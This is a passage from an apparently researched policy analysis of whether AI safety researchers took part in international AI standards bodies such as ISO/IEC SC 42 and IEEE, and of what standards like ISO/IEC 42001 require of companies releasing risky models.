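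### Rivals inside or outside

Cihon wanted standards that rivals would adopt too, because he feared competitors would cut corners on safety. A coalition of democracies can probably agree faster and ask for more, especially on privacy and surveillance, since its standards don't have to be acceptable to China. But if it leaves China out, its members may still feel they have to hurry.

Imbrie and colleagues warned that geopolitical competition could undermine standard-setting and that countries might rush to deploy unsafe systems. They suggested, for instance, that American, Chinese and European experts meet to agree on a definition of robustness and standards for it. They wanted to cooperate with China on safety while competing with it over values. This is sensible in principle, but safety and values are hard to separate in practice. The same SC 42 working group was drafting reports on the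 robustness of neural networks and on bias.

ISO's voting rules also limit what a small coalition can do. Suppose again that 60 countries vote on a draft, 30 of them P-members of the committee. The draft fails if 16 countries vote against it or 11 P-members refuse to support it. The United States and the six recommended partners have seven votes, so they could neither block a text nor pass one. They would need the support of many more of the 38 countries and jurisdictions that Imbrie and colleagues considered.

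A larger bloc could win votes, but it might weaken Cihon's argument for sending researchers. An expert's technical reasons will have less influence on delegates whose governments have already agreed on a position with allies.

In a 2020 paper, Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international regimes to consider whether AI governance needed one central international body or could remain spread over many. A central body might have more political power and avoid duplicated work, and a well-designed one could stop countries from taking each issue to whichever forum suited them. But it might be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. The choice between Cihon's worldwide standards and CSET's coalition involves the same difficulty of combining strictness with wide membership.

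The three gave no general verdict. They thought that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies coordinated among themselves. On their analysis, standards bodies have a plausible place in a fragmented system, but there is little reason to think that SC 42 could coordinate it.

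### Accidents and how to learn from them

In *AI Accidents* (2021), written for US policymakers, Arnold and Toner of CSET made a case for standards that depends less on rivalry. They distinguish three kinds of failure. An AI system may malfunction when it receives unexpected inputs (robustness), it may pursue something subtly different from what its designer intended (specification), or people may be unable to monitor or control it adequately (assurance). In one of their invented scenarios, driverless taxis brake when they detect a face, so a concert advertisement showing Bruce Springsteen's face on city buses causes thousands of collisions.

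They pointed out that in 2021 there was no accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a real system for accident risk. They asked Congress to fund the National AI Testbed that CSET had proposed two years earlier, so that developers could stress-test systems with standardised datasets and code. They wanted NIST to build it, and thought specialised regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration could help develop standards and tests.

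Arnold and Toner also suggested common standards for reporting accidents and near misses. The government could protect confidential information in the reports or make some disclosures compulsory. They named ISO and the OECD as possible forums for international work, and they thought accident prevention could be an opportunity to engage with China, which faces the same risks. Almost all of their recommendations are addressed to Congress and federal agencies, and they do not ask safety researchers to join ISO's committees.

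They acknowledge that testing can prove little. A modern AI system is too complex to test exhaustively, and checking a sample of its decisions may show that it behaves acceptably on average but not that it will behave well in extreme cases. A testing standard would have the same weakness. Reports of real accidents can reveal failures nobody thought to test for, but only after something has gone wrong.

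A month later CSET (2021) gave NIST similar advice on its planned AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. CSET asked for incident report templates and asked NIST to add specification to the list of characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its example of a specification failure was a social media algorithm that keeps people on a site, as instructed, by promoting radicalising content.

CSET also warned NIST not to assume that every AI system has one narrow use. Developers were starting to build many products on a single general-purpose model, so some risks would come from the model and others from the particular product. CSET noted that a framework written five years earlier might not have accommodated the advances in language processing since 2017, so it asked NIST to include a procedure for regular updates. This was good advice, since Roberts and Ziosi later reported the same problem with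 many fairness standards. CSET also wanted the framework kept short, because organisations would be less likely to use a long one voluntarily.

### Certificates for things buyers cannot see

A developer usually knows far more than its customers about how carefully it built a system. Cihon, Moritz Kleinaltenkamp, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum proposed certification as a remedy in a 2021 paper. A certificate gives outsiders some evidence about practices they cannot observe, so a careful company is more likely to be rewarded for its care.

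They warned that certification often fails in one of two ways. A company may display the certificate without changing its practices, or it may follow the rules faithfully and still not achieve their purpose. Better audits can help with the first problem but not the second, which comes from the standard itself.

To keep certificates from going out of date as the technology quickly changes, they recommended emphasising criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and having certifiers adjust the technical criteria over time. But the lasting criteria are probably the least informative for a customer who wants to know whether a particular model is safe, since a well-trained team can still build a dangerous one.

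### The absent diplomats

*AI Standardization and Foreign Policy* (Lorenz, 2021) came from a Berlin think tank that had no part in the Oxford or Georgetown work. The project received funding from the German Federal Foreign Office, and the paper advised foreign policy officials. Lorenz observed that European foreign policy makers discussed AI at the United Nations and the OECD but were absent from the bodies that wrote its technical standards. Governments had traditionally left standards to economics ministries because standards can raise or lower trade barriers.

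Lorenz thought this division of labour was out of date for two reasons. First, when a committee turns an ethical principle into a technical requirement, it affects human rights, which are part of a foreign ministry's work. Standards could also have legal effect in the EU, because under the draft AI Act a company that followed harmonised standards would be presumed to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Second, states were using standards to pursue power. China, the United States, Japan and several others had published strategies for AI standardisation, and Chinese representatives held a growing number of chairmanships and secretariats in standards bodies. He added that US technology companies had been driving standards in information technology for years.

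He suggested two ways for foreign ministries to engage. They could join working groups directly, though their diplomats would need better technical skills, or they could monitor the standards most likely to affect their policies and help civil society groups take part. The second option is closer to Cihon's advice, since participants would be there for their knowledge of the subject rather than to represent a government.

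Lorenz warned that standards bodies cannot fill gaps left by political institutions and that diplomats should not "over-legalize or over-politicize" them. It isn't obvious how a foreign ministry could enter a committee to protect its country's interests without making the committee more political. Cihon had hoped researchers would establish themselves before committees became more political, but by 2021 Lorenz was already describing governments' growing political influence over AI standardisation.

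| Author | Aim | Mechanism | Who must act | Admitted limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cihon (2019) | Safer AI worldwide | Standards that rivals share | AI researchers and laboratories | Standards are not a complete solution; markets will not supply them for basic research |
| CSET (2019 comments) | Trustworthy AI and US leadership | Research and a testbed, followed by standards | NIST and other federal agencies | Unclear where standards are ripe |
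| Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | Safe AI research and products | International standards, including a process for safe development | NIST, with US companies and academics | An international standard may prove inadequate |
| Imbrie and colleagues | AI that supports democratic values | Allied coordination and a common market | The United States and its allies | Coordination needs compromise; rivalry could start a race to the bottom |
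| Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) | Effective international governance | A well-designed central body, or coordination among many | States and international institutions | A bad central body may be worse than fragmentation |
| Arnold and Toner | Fewer AI accidents | Standard tests and incident reports | Congress, NIST and regulators | Nobody can test modern systems exhaustively |
| Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp, Schuett and Baum (2021) | Ethical practice that outsiders can recognise | Certification | Certifiers and developers | Certificates can be empty or miss their purpose |
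| Lorenz | Human rights and European influence | Foreign ministries take part in or monitor standards work | European foreign policy makers | Scarce resources; standards cannot replace political decisions |

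## Whether safety researchers and AI laboratories took part, and what they changed

Cihon's plan needed people from AI research to attend standards committees, but in 2019 hardly any did. Of the leading AI organisations, he found only Google and Microsoft on the US committee that mirrors SC 42, and none on its British counterpart. Almost anyone could join IEEE's projects, but they had very few volunteers from these organisations. He based this last point on observing one working group and interviewing the chair of another, not on a count.

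Some of those absent cared about standards but saw them as a task for later. OpenAI, for instance, said in its charter that it expected to share research on standards in the future, when it would publish less of its other work. The Partnership on AI was developing best practices rather than formal standards.

Cihon thought that influence requires expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of the institutions, and that AI researchers had only the first two. He adapted the list from *The New Global Rulers*, by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. In the book, the last item concerns how well a country's own standards system matches the structure of ISO and IEC. Cihon widened it to cover anyone who knows how to work within that structure. People acquire information and institutional knowledge mostly by reading drafts and going to meetings, so researchers who stayed away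 would probably continue to lack both. This is partly why he thought a seat was worth having even while SC 42's projects were still preliminary.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Five years later, in April 2024, the American committee had 42 participants, according to the roster in INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Many were companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. Five were parts of the federal government and two were universities. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the roster.

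The roster also omits Google, although INCITS's *AI*, another page about the same committee, lists a Google employee as vice chair, so the roster may be incomplete. It is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined, and either could have joined since. Both laboratories already had a major investor on the committee, Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon for Anthropic, but an investor's standards staff won't necessarily know what worries a laboratory's safety researchers.

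The committee's chair comes from CertientAI, its secretary from Accenture and its international representative from Microsoft. The two companies that Cihon found there in 2019 therefore hold two of the four offices. Google's involvement doesn't show that anyone from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, took part. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) name the same Google employee as SC 42's proposed representative to a society of film and television engineers. This is ordinary work for a large company's standards staff and has little to do with research on advanced AI. Cihon had suggested that companies connect these staff with their research teams, but outsiders would have trouble observing whether they did.

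The laboratories could easily afford the membership fee, so it can't have kept them away. If they did stay away, they probably thought their staff had better uses for their time.

### The Partnership on AI and other liaisons

SC 42 established a liaison with the Partnership on AI in October 2019, six months after Cihon recommended one. His recommendation may have had little influence, because according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 had already agreed at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, to approach the Partnership.

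An archived ISO page from December 2020 lists the Partnership among eight organisations with Category A status. By June 2026 ISO's list had grown to 26, and the Partnership was still on it. The newcomers include IEEE, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and MLCommons, the consortium responsible for the MLPerf benchmarks. SC 42 approved the MLCommons liaison in 2024 and chose five people, one of them provisionally, to represent the subcommittee at MLCommons.

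The 2026 list includes no organisation devoted to risks from advanced AI, nor does it include the Frontier Model Forum, through which several leading laboratories cooperate on safety. Other public interests are better represented. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have Category A status, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a liaison with one working group. A safety organisation with enough members in enough countries could presumably have obtained the trade unions' status. Most safety groups are small research institutes without members, so they would not qualify.

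It is hard to tell how much the Partnership did with its status. In October 2024 SC 42 reappointed people to 27 editorial posts, and the resolutions list a country, not a liaison organisation, for each one. But the Partnership could have sent comments and nominated experts without supplying an editor.

### Safety non-profits and individual experts

The American roster includes the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival and had funded Cihon's report. So by April 2024, at least one organisation from the community Cihon was addressing had taken his advice and joined a mirror committee.

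Joining commits a member to very little. INCITS says that participation can range from monitoring the committee's activities to contributing material and commenting on drafts, and that every member may attend SC 42's international meetings. The roster lists the Berkeley charity as a member but doesn't show whether it did any of this.

India's records show that registered experts don't always do the work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* includes notes on whether each person was still active. Two experts from Wadhwani AI, a non-profit, had said they would contribute to ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. The bureau marked both "No further response", and one had left the organisation. Most countries don't publish notes like these, so a count of registered experts will usually overstate how many are working.

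Individuals without an employer's backing are easier to find at IEEE, as one would expect from its looser rules on joining. IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)* lists the affiliation of several committee members as "Self". Others come from Alibaba, Huawei and universities in Spain and Colombia.

### The April 2026 plenary

SC 42 held its 17th plenary in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), in the trade publication IDM, reported that over 250 AI experts and more than 35 national bodies attended, including delegates from the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Australia and New Zealand. That averages about seven people per country, although large delegations probably account for much of the total.

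IDM lists countries but not employers, so the figures can't show how many of the 250 worked for AI companies, how many were academics and how many, if any, were safety researchers. SC 42's own documents also identify people by country rather than employer. Its resolutions list the chair of the American committee as "US", for example, though he worked for Intel when he invited new members to join and later for CertientAI.

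An outsider can sometimes work out a participant's employer from another source. Xiaoqi Cao from China edits ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. IEEE's committee has a member of the same name from Huawei, who is probably the same person. If so, a telecommunications company seems to have supplied the editor for a specification on keeping automated systems under human control, a central concern of AI safety.

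SC 42 renewed 27 editorial posts in 2024. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom held four each, and South Korea held three. The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry and is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had two, both held by the same man. American companies may prefer to influence drafts through comments, or may not think these projects are worth an editor's time.

### European drafting and the American consortium

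The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have their own AI committee, JTC 21. Fort notes that the EU AI Office oversees the development of standards meant to support the AI Act. A safety group has more reason to work on these standards than on most of SC 42's, since harmonised standards have legal effect. The two committees also exchange work. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21 in October 2021, and that a year later SC 42 set up a group to consider which European projects the two might develop jointly. A requirement that a small group got into a European draft could therefore spread to an international one. European committees also adopt international texts, however, and may then have little left to negotiate.

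In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic were more willing to join a body convened by their own government. In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST would lead, with more than 200 members. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta were among them and that the consortium would work on safety standards with academics and civil society groups. NIST (2024) also listed METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR and OpenAI were still on NIST's list in April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had joined the consortium two months before the April 2024 INCITS roster, on which neither appeared. The consortium cannot vote on an ISO standard, but NIST is a member of the American mirror committee and could take the consortium's ideas there. The membership lists contain only names,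 so they don't show whether METR or the laboratories changed any of NIST's guidance.

### How to recognise influence

To trace a change in a standard to a particular person, an outsider would need the old wording, the comment or draft that proposed a change, the committee's response and the new wording. It would also help to know whether anyone else had asked for the same thing, because if six countries and a safety researcher all object to a clause, the researcher may have made no difference.

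Telecommunications offers an example of good evidence, in which a proposal, its supporter and the part of the standard it affected are all public. Cihon reports that when companies were negotiating the 5G standard, Huawei supported polar coding, a technique for correcting errors in transmitted data. The standard adopted it for the control channel, through which phones and the network coordinate.

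SC 42 makes this sort of tracing difficult. Its working groups do keep track of comments and of what they decided about each one, but ISO requires a user account for access to the committee's working documents. What the public can see is mostly resolutions, meeting summaries and finished standards. These contain eight changes to texts, scopes or the work programme that an outsider can follow at least part of the way:

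| Date | Change | Proposer on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Bring "societal concerns" into SC 42's remit, which had excluded them | Not named | ISO and IEC ratified the remit, and SC 42 began a report on ethics and societal concerns in 2019 |
| October 2018 | New project on risk assessment | Germany | SC 42 planned a ballot, which probably led to ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, with a German editor |
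| October 2018 | New project on managing data analytics | India | ISO/IEC 24668, with an Indian editor |
| April 2019 | One definition of artificial intelligence in place of five | Working group on foundational standards | The group adopted it |
| April 2019 | New scope clause for ISO/IEC 22989, on terminology | Working group on foundational standards | SC 42 approved it |
| October 2024 | New scope clause for ISO/IEC 24970, on logging events in AI systems | Not named | SC 42 approved it unanimously |
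| October 2024 | New scope clause for ISO/IEC 42111, on AI systems that use few resources | Not named | SC 42 approved it, with Canada and Germany abstaining |
| April 2026 | New standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Singapore | Under consideration |

SC 42 also renamed ISO/IEC 25059 in 2024, changing "quality model" to "quality models".

These cases show that countries can put subjects on the agenda and sometimes provide the editor as well, but no laboratory, safety organisation or individual researcher is identified as the source of any change. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1 credits only the working group for the new definition of artificial intelligence, which replaced five others and could affect every later standard that relies on the term.

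The evidence is too poor to distinguish a modest success by safety researchers from complete failure. If one of them had persuaded a working group to add a demanding test to a draft, these documents would look much the same. She could describe what she had done in public, but readers could not check her account unless somebody released the comments. People who want to fund this kind of work therefore have no good way of learning whether earlier efforts succeeded.

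### Objections that failed

The resolutions from SC 42's October 2024 meeting show more clearly how disagreement works, because they list the countries that objected. SC 42 passed 34 resolutions, nine of them over at least one objection. The United Kingdom objected to six of those nine and the United States to four.

One disputed proposal, from an Indian project editor, was a specification for assessing the reliability of AI systems. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed sending it to a ballot. Another was guidance on the quality of data produced by generative AI, which Germany opposed as well. Both went to a ballot on whether to start a project, so the objectors could still defeat the proposals or change the drafts later.

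The resolutions don't give reasons for the objections, and the objectors may have thought the proposals premature, redundant or badly drafted. Still, the record suggests that a researcher who wanted to stop a project would have to persuade people in several countries. Even if she spent a year convincing the American committee that the project was a bad idea, and the American delegation objected, SC 42 could go ahead.

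### Whether one researcher can matter

The best evidence for Cihon's claim that one researcher's involvement could be "quite impactful" comes from the few people who have participated in SC 42 for years.

In 2019 he thought SC 42's technical report on the robustness of neural networks was part of the most valuable work a researcher could join. SC 42 had already confirmed an editor for it, Arnault Ioualalen of France, in October 2018. Ioualalen later edited the second part of the series, on formal methods, and by October 2024 he was editing a third, on statistical methods. Adam Leon Smith of the United Kingdom took over the report on bias in April 2019. By late 2024 he was editing the standard on logging and another document on bias, and SC 42 had reappointed him to run its joint group on testing.

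An editor prepares each draft and decides how to word the group's conclusions. The group can reject that wording, but someone who edits for six years on closely related subjects almost certainly affects the result. These careers support the general claim that individual experts can shape standards, but they are weaker support for Cihon's advice to AI researchers, most of whom would want to take part alongside another job.

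Time is a bigger burden than the membership fee. SC 42 holds two plenaries a year, usually of about a week, and its working groups meet by teleconference in between. Suppose a researcher attends both plenaries and spends half a day a week on drafts and calls for the other 50 weeks. That adds up to about seven working weeks a year, or 21 over a three-year project. If she has a one-in-ten chance of getting one valuable requirement into the standard, each such requirement takes an average of about 210 weeks of research time, or more than four years. These numbers are invented, and a more generous guess about her chances would shorten that time a lot. The time would be well spent on a requirement that makes the leading laboratories safer, but wasted if nobody adopts the standard.

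Travel was a further obstacle, as the first four plenaries were in Beijing, California, Dublin and Tokyo. The pandemic removed it for a while. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, all six plenaries from April 2020 to November 2022 were virtual. Researchers who took Cihon's advice promptly could have attended two and a half years of international meetings from home, while SC 42 was beginning work on its AI management standard. People could also join the April 2023 meeting in Berlin remotely.

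Large companies can take part far more easily. Their standards staff attend as part of their jobs, and a company with offices in many countries can join several national committees, as Microsoft did for Open XML. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung warned in general terms about the number of industry employees in standards bodies, and the American roster supports their concern. Most of the 42 participants are companies, and only one is an existential risk charity. A company can get in a safety researcher's way without opposing safety, because it may only want a requirement that its procedures already satisfy, and its staff will have more time to argue for the wording.

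### The advantage of an empty room

Supporters of standards work reply that a small group can gain a great deal when others stay away. A researcher on the American committee competes with dozens of organisations for attention. In a country where only five or six people follow SC 42, she might write most of the national comments. Both countries' comments go to the same committee, and each country has one vote.

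Fort gives the reply some support. She compared three possible groups of countries for writing standards on frontier AI and rated the one modelled on SC 42's membership high on legitimacy but low on expertise. If she is right, someone who understands the most advanced models would bring rare and useful knowledge to such a group. Fort also found in 2024 that government AI safety institutes had so far done fairly little in standard-setting, so they had not yet supplied the missing expertise.

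Small participants have succeeded in international standards bodies before. A consortium of smaller companies won ISO's approval for a document format before Microsoft submitted its competing format, Open XML. Cihon also describes the American machine tools industry, which did not try to influence international standards for its products and then declined badly. Its German and Italian competitors took part and stayed strong. Many other things affect an industry's fortunes, so this is only weak evidence that absence from the committees caused the decline.

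The document format precedent is less encouraging than it first appears. The smaller companies got their standard, but Microsoft then arrived with more people and got its own as well. If a safety group wins a strict requirement while the laboratories are absent, the laboratories may turn up for the next revision or propose a milder standard on the same subject. The requirement may also be one that the laboratories cannot follow, because nobody who trains frontier models was there to point out the problem.

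SC 42 is becoming more crowded too. Its Category A liaisons more than tripled between the end of 2020 and June 2026, and over 250 experts came to Singapore. So the reply was probably strongest in the first few years, before the success of large language models brought governments and companies to the subject. It may still hold in a small mirror committee, or on a new project with few experts.

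## What the published standards contain and how long they took

Cihon offered two prototypes that researchers on standards committees could propose, a safety process for AI research and a common measure of what AI systems can do. He also identified three existing drafts that he thought deserved researchers' attention. By 2026, SC 42 and IEEE had published enough to show how much of this ended up in a standard.

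### Two prototypes

Cihon knew that AI safety was a young field. He wanted to start by collecting current best practices, because many laboratories with ambitions in advanced AI had no focus on safety, and he thought even tentative practices would be better than none.

The simplest form of his process standard was a checklist on which researchers would record the specification, robustness measures and assurance methods before starting a project. The joint reply to NIST proposed much the same checklist two months later.

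He expected a series of standards to grow out of this. One would define high-risk projects, or sort projects into several risk tiers, as functional safety standards do. Another would describe the precautions for each tier, and others would cover certification and monitoring. Eventually a third party might certify a laboratory and check its claims, for instance by monitoring in real time how researchers used large amounts of computing hardware. Because training an advanced model takes a lot of hardware, this monitoring could in principle detect a project that the laboratory hadn't declared.

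The second prototype was a way to assess the capabilities of AI systems consistently around the world. It could help identify systems dangerous enough for the stricter tiers. Governments could also use it in an agreement on AI, and Cihon compared it to ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which support the Paris climate agreement. He thought researchers might build it from existing benchmarks such as GLUE, which combined nine tests of language understanding. But he warned that a measurement standard could not come before the fundamental research.

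The warning proved correct for GLUE. Language models overtook its human baseline later in 2019, and researchers introduced a harder benchmark the same year. If SC 42 had begun a capability standard based on GLUE when the report came out, the tests would have stopped distinguishing the leading systems long before the standard was ready for a final vote.

SC 42 has made little progress towards a shared measure of capability. Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, was still under consideration in April 2026. In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi found an IEEE project, P3419, to set criteria for evaluating large language models.

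### The three drafts

The draft that Cihon rated highest, SC 42's report on the robustness of neural networks, came out in 2021 as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. TR stands for technical report, a type of document that provides information but contains no requirements for developers to meet.

The second part of the series covers formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a network's output stays within certain limits for a defined set of inputs. An engineer could use such a proof to certify a small network in a machine. The methods become much harder to apply as networks grow, and they are far from proving anything as general about a large language model.

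Cihon recommended IEEE's P7001, on transparency, because a standard measure of transparency might help governments monitor a future agreement on advanced AI. IEEE published it as IEEE 7001-2021. An inspector can use a transparency scale to assess a laboratory, but someone else has to decide what level the laboratory must reach.

P7009, on fail-safe design, took much longer. IEEE's request to start the project dates from July 2017, and the standard came out in 2024. It had the most promising aim of the three drafts, but safe failure is easiest to define for a machine with a known job, such as a self-driving car, which can pull over and stop. It is harder to define for a chatbot, which cannot take back dangerous instructions it has already given someone.

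All three projects produced a published document, and the robustness series shows that a standard can include some technical safety research. None of the documents provides the process for AI research that Cihon wanted.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, a later standard on AI management systems, comes closer. It was not on Cihon's list of SC 42's projects in January 2019. It was published on 18 December 2023 and is 51 pages long (IEC, 2023). A management system here is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) describes a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting on the results. It also describes the standard as managing risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

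India adopted the standard without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). An organisation that follows it must have an AI policy, assess its risks, assess the effects of its systems on people and society, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures for reducing risk, such as keeping event logs and documenting where data came from.

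SC 42 took some of this from a template. ISO gives its management standards the same clause numbers and titles and some of the same text, so that a company can run its systems for quality, security and AI together. This left the committee less room to experiment. The clauses do not mention dangerous capabilities, but they do require every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, a requirement that probably comes from the template.

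### A model with a dangerous capability

Suppose a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 is about to release a general-purpose AI model when its engineers discover that the model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help.

The certificate might not cover this model, because under clause 4.3 the company sets the boundaries of its own management system. It must consider its circumstances and the needs of interested parties when it does so. If it drew the boundary around one division, the duties apply only to that division. A company could perhaps certify its customer-service products and leave out its research laboratory.

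If the model is within the boundary, the discovery should lead to a new risk assessment, because Clause 8.2 requires one at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur. A company could try to avoid this by arguing that its knowledge had changed but the model had not, though an auditor might reject that argument. Clause 6.1.4 also requires an assessment of the model's impact that covers foreseeable misuse and the consequences for society, so the company could not leave out possible use by criminals.

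The company would then compare the risk with its criteria for acceptable risk. Clause 6.1.1 requires a company to have these criteria but lets it decide what they are. For example, company A might decide never to release a model that can break into networks unaided, while company B might accept any risk that its insurance covers. Both could satisfy the clause, even though finding that a model had this ability would stop A from releasing it, while B might still go ahead.

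Company B still has to decide how to treat the risk. Under clause 6.1.3, it must compare its safeguards with the controls in Annex A and give a reason for each control it leaves out. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. They work for the company, and the clause does not require them to consult a regulator or an outside expert.

Two of the controls come close to setting conditions for release. Under A.6.2.4, the company defines measures for checking the system and criteria for using them. Under A.6.2.5, it draws up a deployment plan and ensures that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". But the company chooses the measures and the requirements, and it can omit either control if it can justify doing so.

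Clauses 4 to 10 and Annex A contain no capability threshold, no prescribed test and no rule that stops a deployment. Annex B gives guidance on carrying out the controls, but companies need not justify departing from it.

The standard can still help hold a company to a rule it has already set. If company A released the model despite its own rule, an auditor could record a nonconformity, and clause 10.2 would require the company to deal with the consequences and consider how to prevent a repeat. The law can also set a limit, because the company's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

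An employee who disagreed with company B's decision might also have a way to raise the objection. Control A.3.3 is a process for reporting concerns about the company's role, and the guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, qualified staff with powers to investigate, and protection from reprisals. At a company that had never had such a process, it could matter more than the risk assessment.

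This partly supports Cihon's claim that standards can contain useful safety requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products, and an auditor can check most of it. To pass, a laboratory would need to have considered how people might misuse its model, but it could still pass if it had documented a grave risk and accepted it.

### Risk management and functional safety

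A note to clause 6.1.1 gives no threshold for acceptable risk but refers companies to ISO/IEC 23894 for help in deciding how much risk to take. IEC (2023) dates that standard to 6 February 2023 and describes it as guidance that any organisation can customise. According to a catalogue entry for the European edition, ISO/IEC (2024), an organisation defines its scope and risk criteria, then identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, chooses treatments, and monitors and records the results. The annexes list common sources of AI risk and relate this process to each stage of a system's life.

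A company new to the subject could learn a lot from this document, and the list of risk sources might help it notice something it had missed. But the company again chooses its own criteria, and an auditor has nothing to enforce because the document offers only guidance.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, follows most closely from functional safety, the precedent Cihon most admired. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. It is also a technical report, so it contains no requirements.

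Its subject, functional safety, also fits the example poorly because it starts from a piece of equipment and the ways that equipment could hurt someone. If a model controls a robot arm, engineers can add a separate device that cuts the power when a person comes too close. But they cannot list in advance every use people will find for a general-purpose model, and it has no single power switch once copies are running in many places.

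### The prototype beside the standard

ISO/IEC 42001 covers more of Cihon's process standard than its silence on dangerous capabilities might suggest. Most of his steps have a rough counterpart in it:

| Step in the prototype | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification before research | A.6.2.2: document the requirements for a new system | The company may justify leaving the control out |
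| Measures for robustness | A.6.2.4: define how to check the system, and the criteria | A common test or pass mark |
| Methods of assurance | A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8: monitor the system and keep event logs | A duty to keep logs before the system is in use |
| Risk tiers | Clause 6.1.1: set criteria for acceptable risk | Tiers that are the same for every laboratory |
| Third-party certification | Certification of the organisation's management system | Certificates for particular high-risk projects |
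| Monitoring of computing hardware | A.4.5: document the computing resources that a system uses | An outside monitor |

The last row illustrates the gap between the two. A company that follows A.4.5 records the hardware used for each system, which is the information an outside monitor would want, but the record stays inside the company unless an auditor or a regulator asks for it.

The prototype also covered research, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that provide or use products and services, so a laboratory that sold nothing would fall outside its intended audience. This gap is smaller than it looked in 2019, because commercially successful laboratories now sell access to their models and several of the standard's controls cover development.

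SC 42 may yet publish more on certification. In July 2024 a ballot opened on a proposed framework, numbered 25336, for schemes that certify AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2024). The framework would guide the people who design such schemes, but they would still need to find tests.

### How long the drafting took

AI changed a great deal while the committees were writing. The table below includes BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018 and researchers adapted to narrow tasks such as sorting text into categories. The other systems are OpenAI's.

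| Document | Work began | AI system of the time | Published | AI system of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027, bias | By January 2019 | BERT | 2021 | GPT-3 |
| ISO/IEC 22989, terminology | By January 2019 | BERT | 2022 | GPT-3 |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | Probably October 2018 | BERT | February 2023 | ChatGPT |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | After January 2019 | GPT-2 or later | December 2023 | GPT-4 |
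| IEEE 7003, algorithmic bias | By January 2019 | BERT | 2024 | GPT-4o |

Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. If the risk management standard began with Germany's proposal of October 2018, it took 52 months. The terminology standard took at least three years, although much of it is definitions.

IEEE was no faster, despite its looser rules. In 2019 Cihon thought that the low-numbered projects in the P7000 series had about a year left and urged researchers to hurry. P7003, the fourth in the series, took about five more years, so researchers could have joined a year or two after the expected end date and still had time to influence the text.

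### The advantages of arriving early

ISO/IEC 42001 better supports his advice to start soon. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its success with the public brought many people to AI policy for the first time. In Britain, anyone with a free account could read the draft standard and comment on it, but the AI Standards Hub, a British project that helps people take part in standards work, warned that comments would close on 2 January 2023. Someone who became interested in AI policy on the day of ChatGPT's release would have had 33 days to comment, including the Christmas holidays.

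The text was nearly fixed after that. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is dated 22 September 2023, when only the yes-or-no vote remained.

One expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought a newcomer would need over 18 months to become comfortable in standards-making. By that estimate, someone who followed Cihon's advice in April 2019 would have been ready in late 2020, while someone who started in December 2022 would have been ready in mid-2024, about six months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out.

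Early wording can also last. The working group that chose a single definition of artificial intelligence in April 2019 was writing what became ISO/IEC 22989, the source of ISO/IEC 42001's basic terms. National bodies then copy the finished text. The Slovenian standards body published its edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2026, after Europe had adopted the standard, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) identifies the content as the 2023 text. A sentence added to the draft in 2022 could therefore appear in a national standard published four years later.

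So people who arrived early did have more chances to change the text, but it is less clear that they had anything valuable to add. A shared definition of AI doesn't make a model safer, though it does save later committees from having to argue about one.

### Rules that go out of date

The main objection to early standards is that committees cannot write good rules about something scientists do not yet understand. Cihon thought standards bodies were well suited to deciding which research was mature enough to include, and he pointed out that both ISO and IEEE have procedures for updating a standard as the field progresses.

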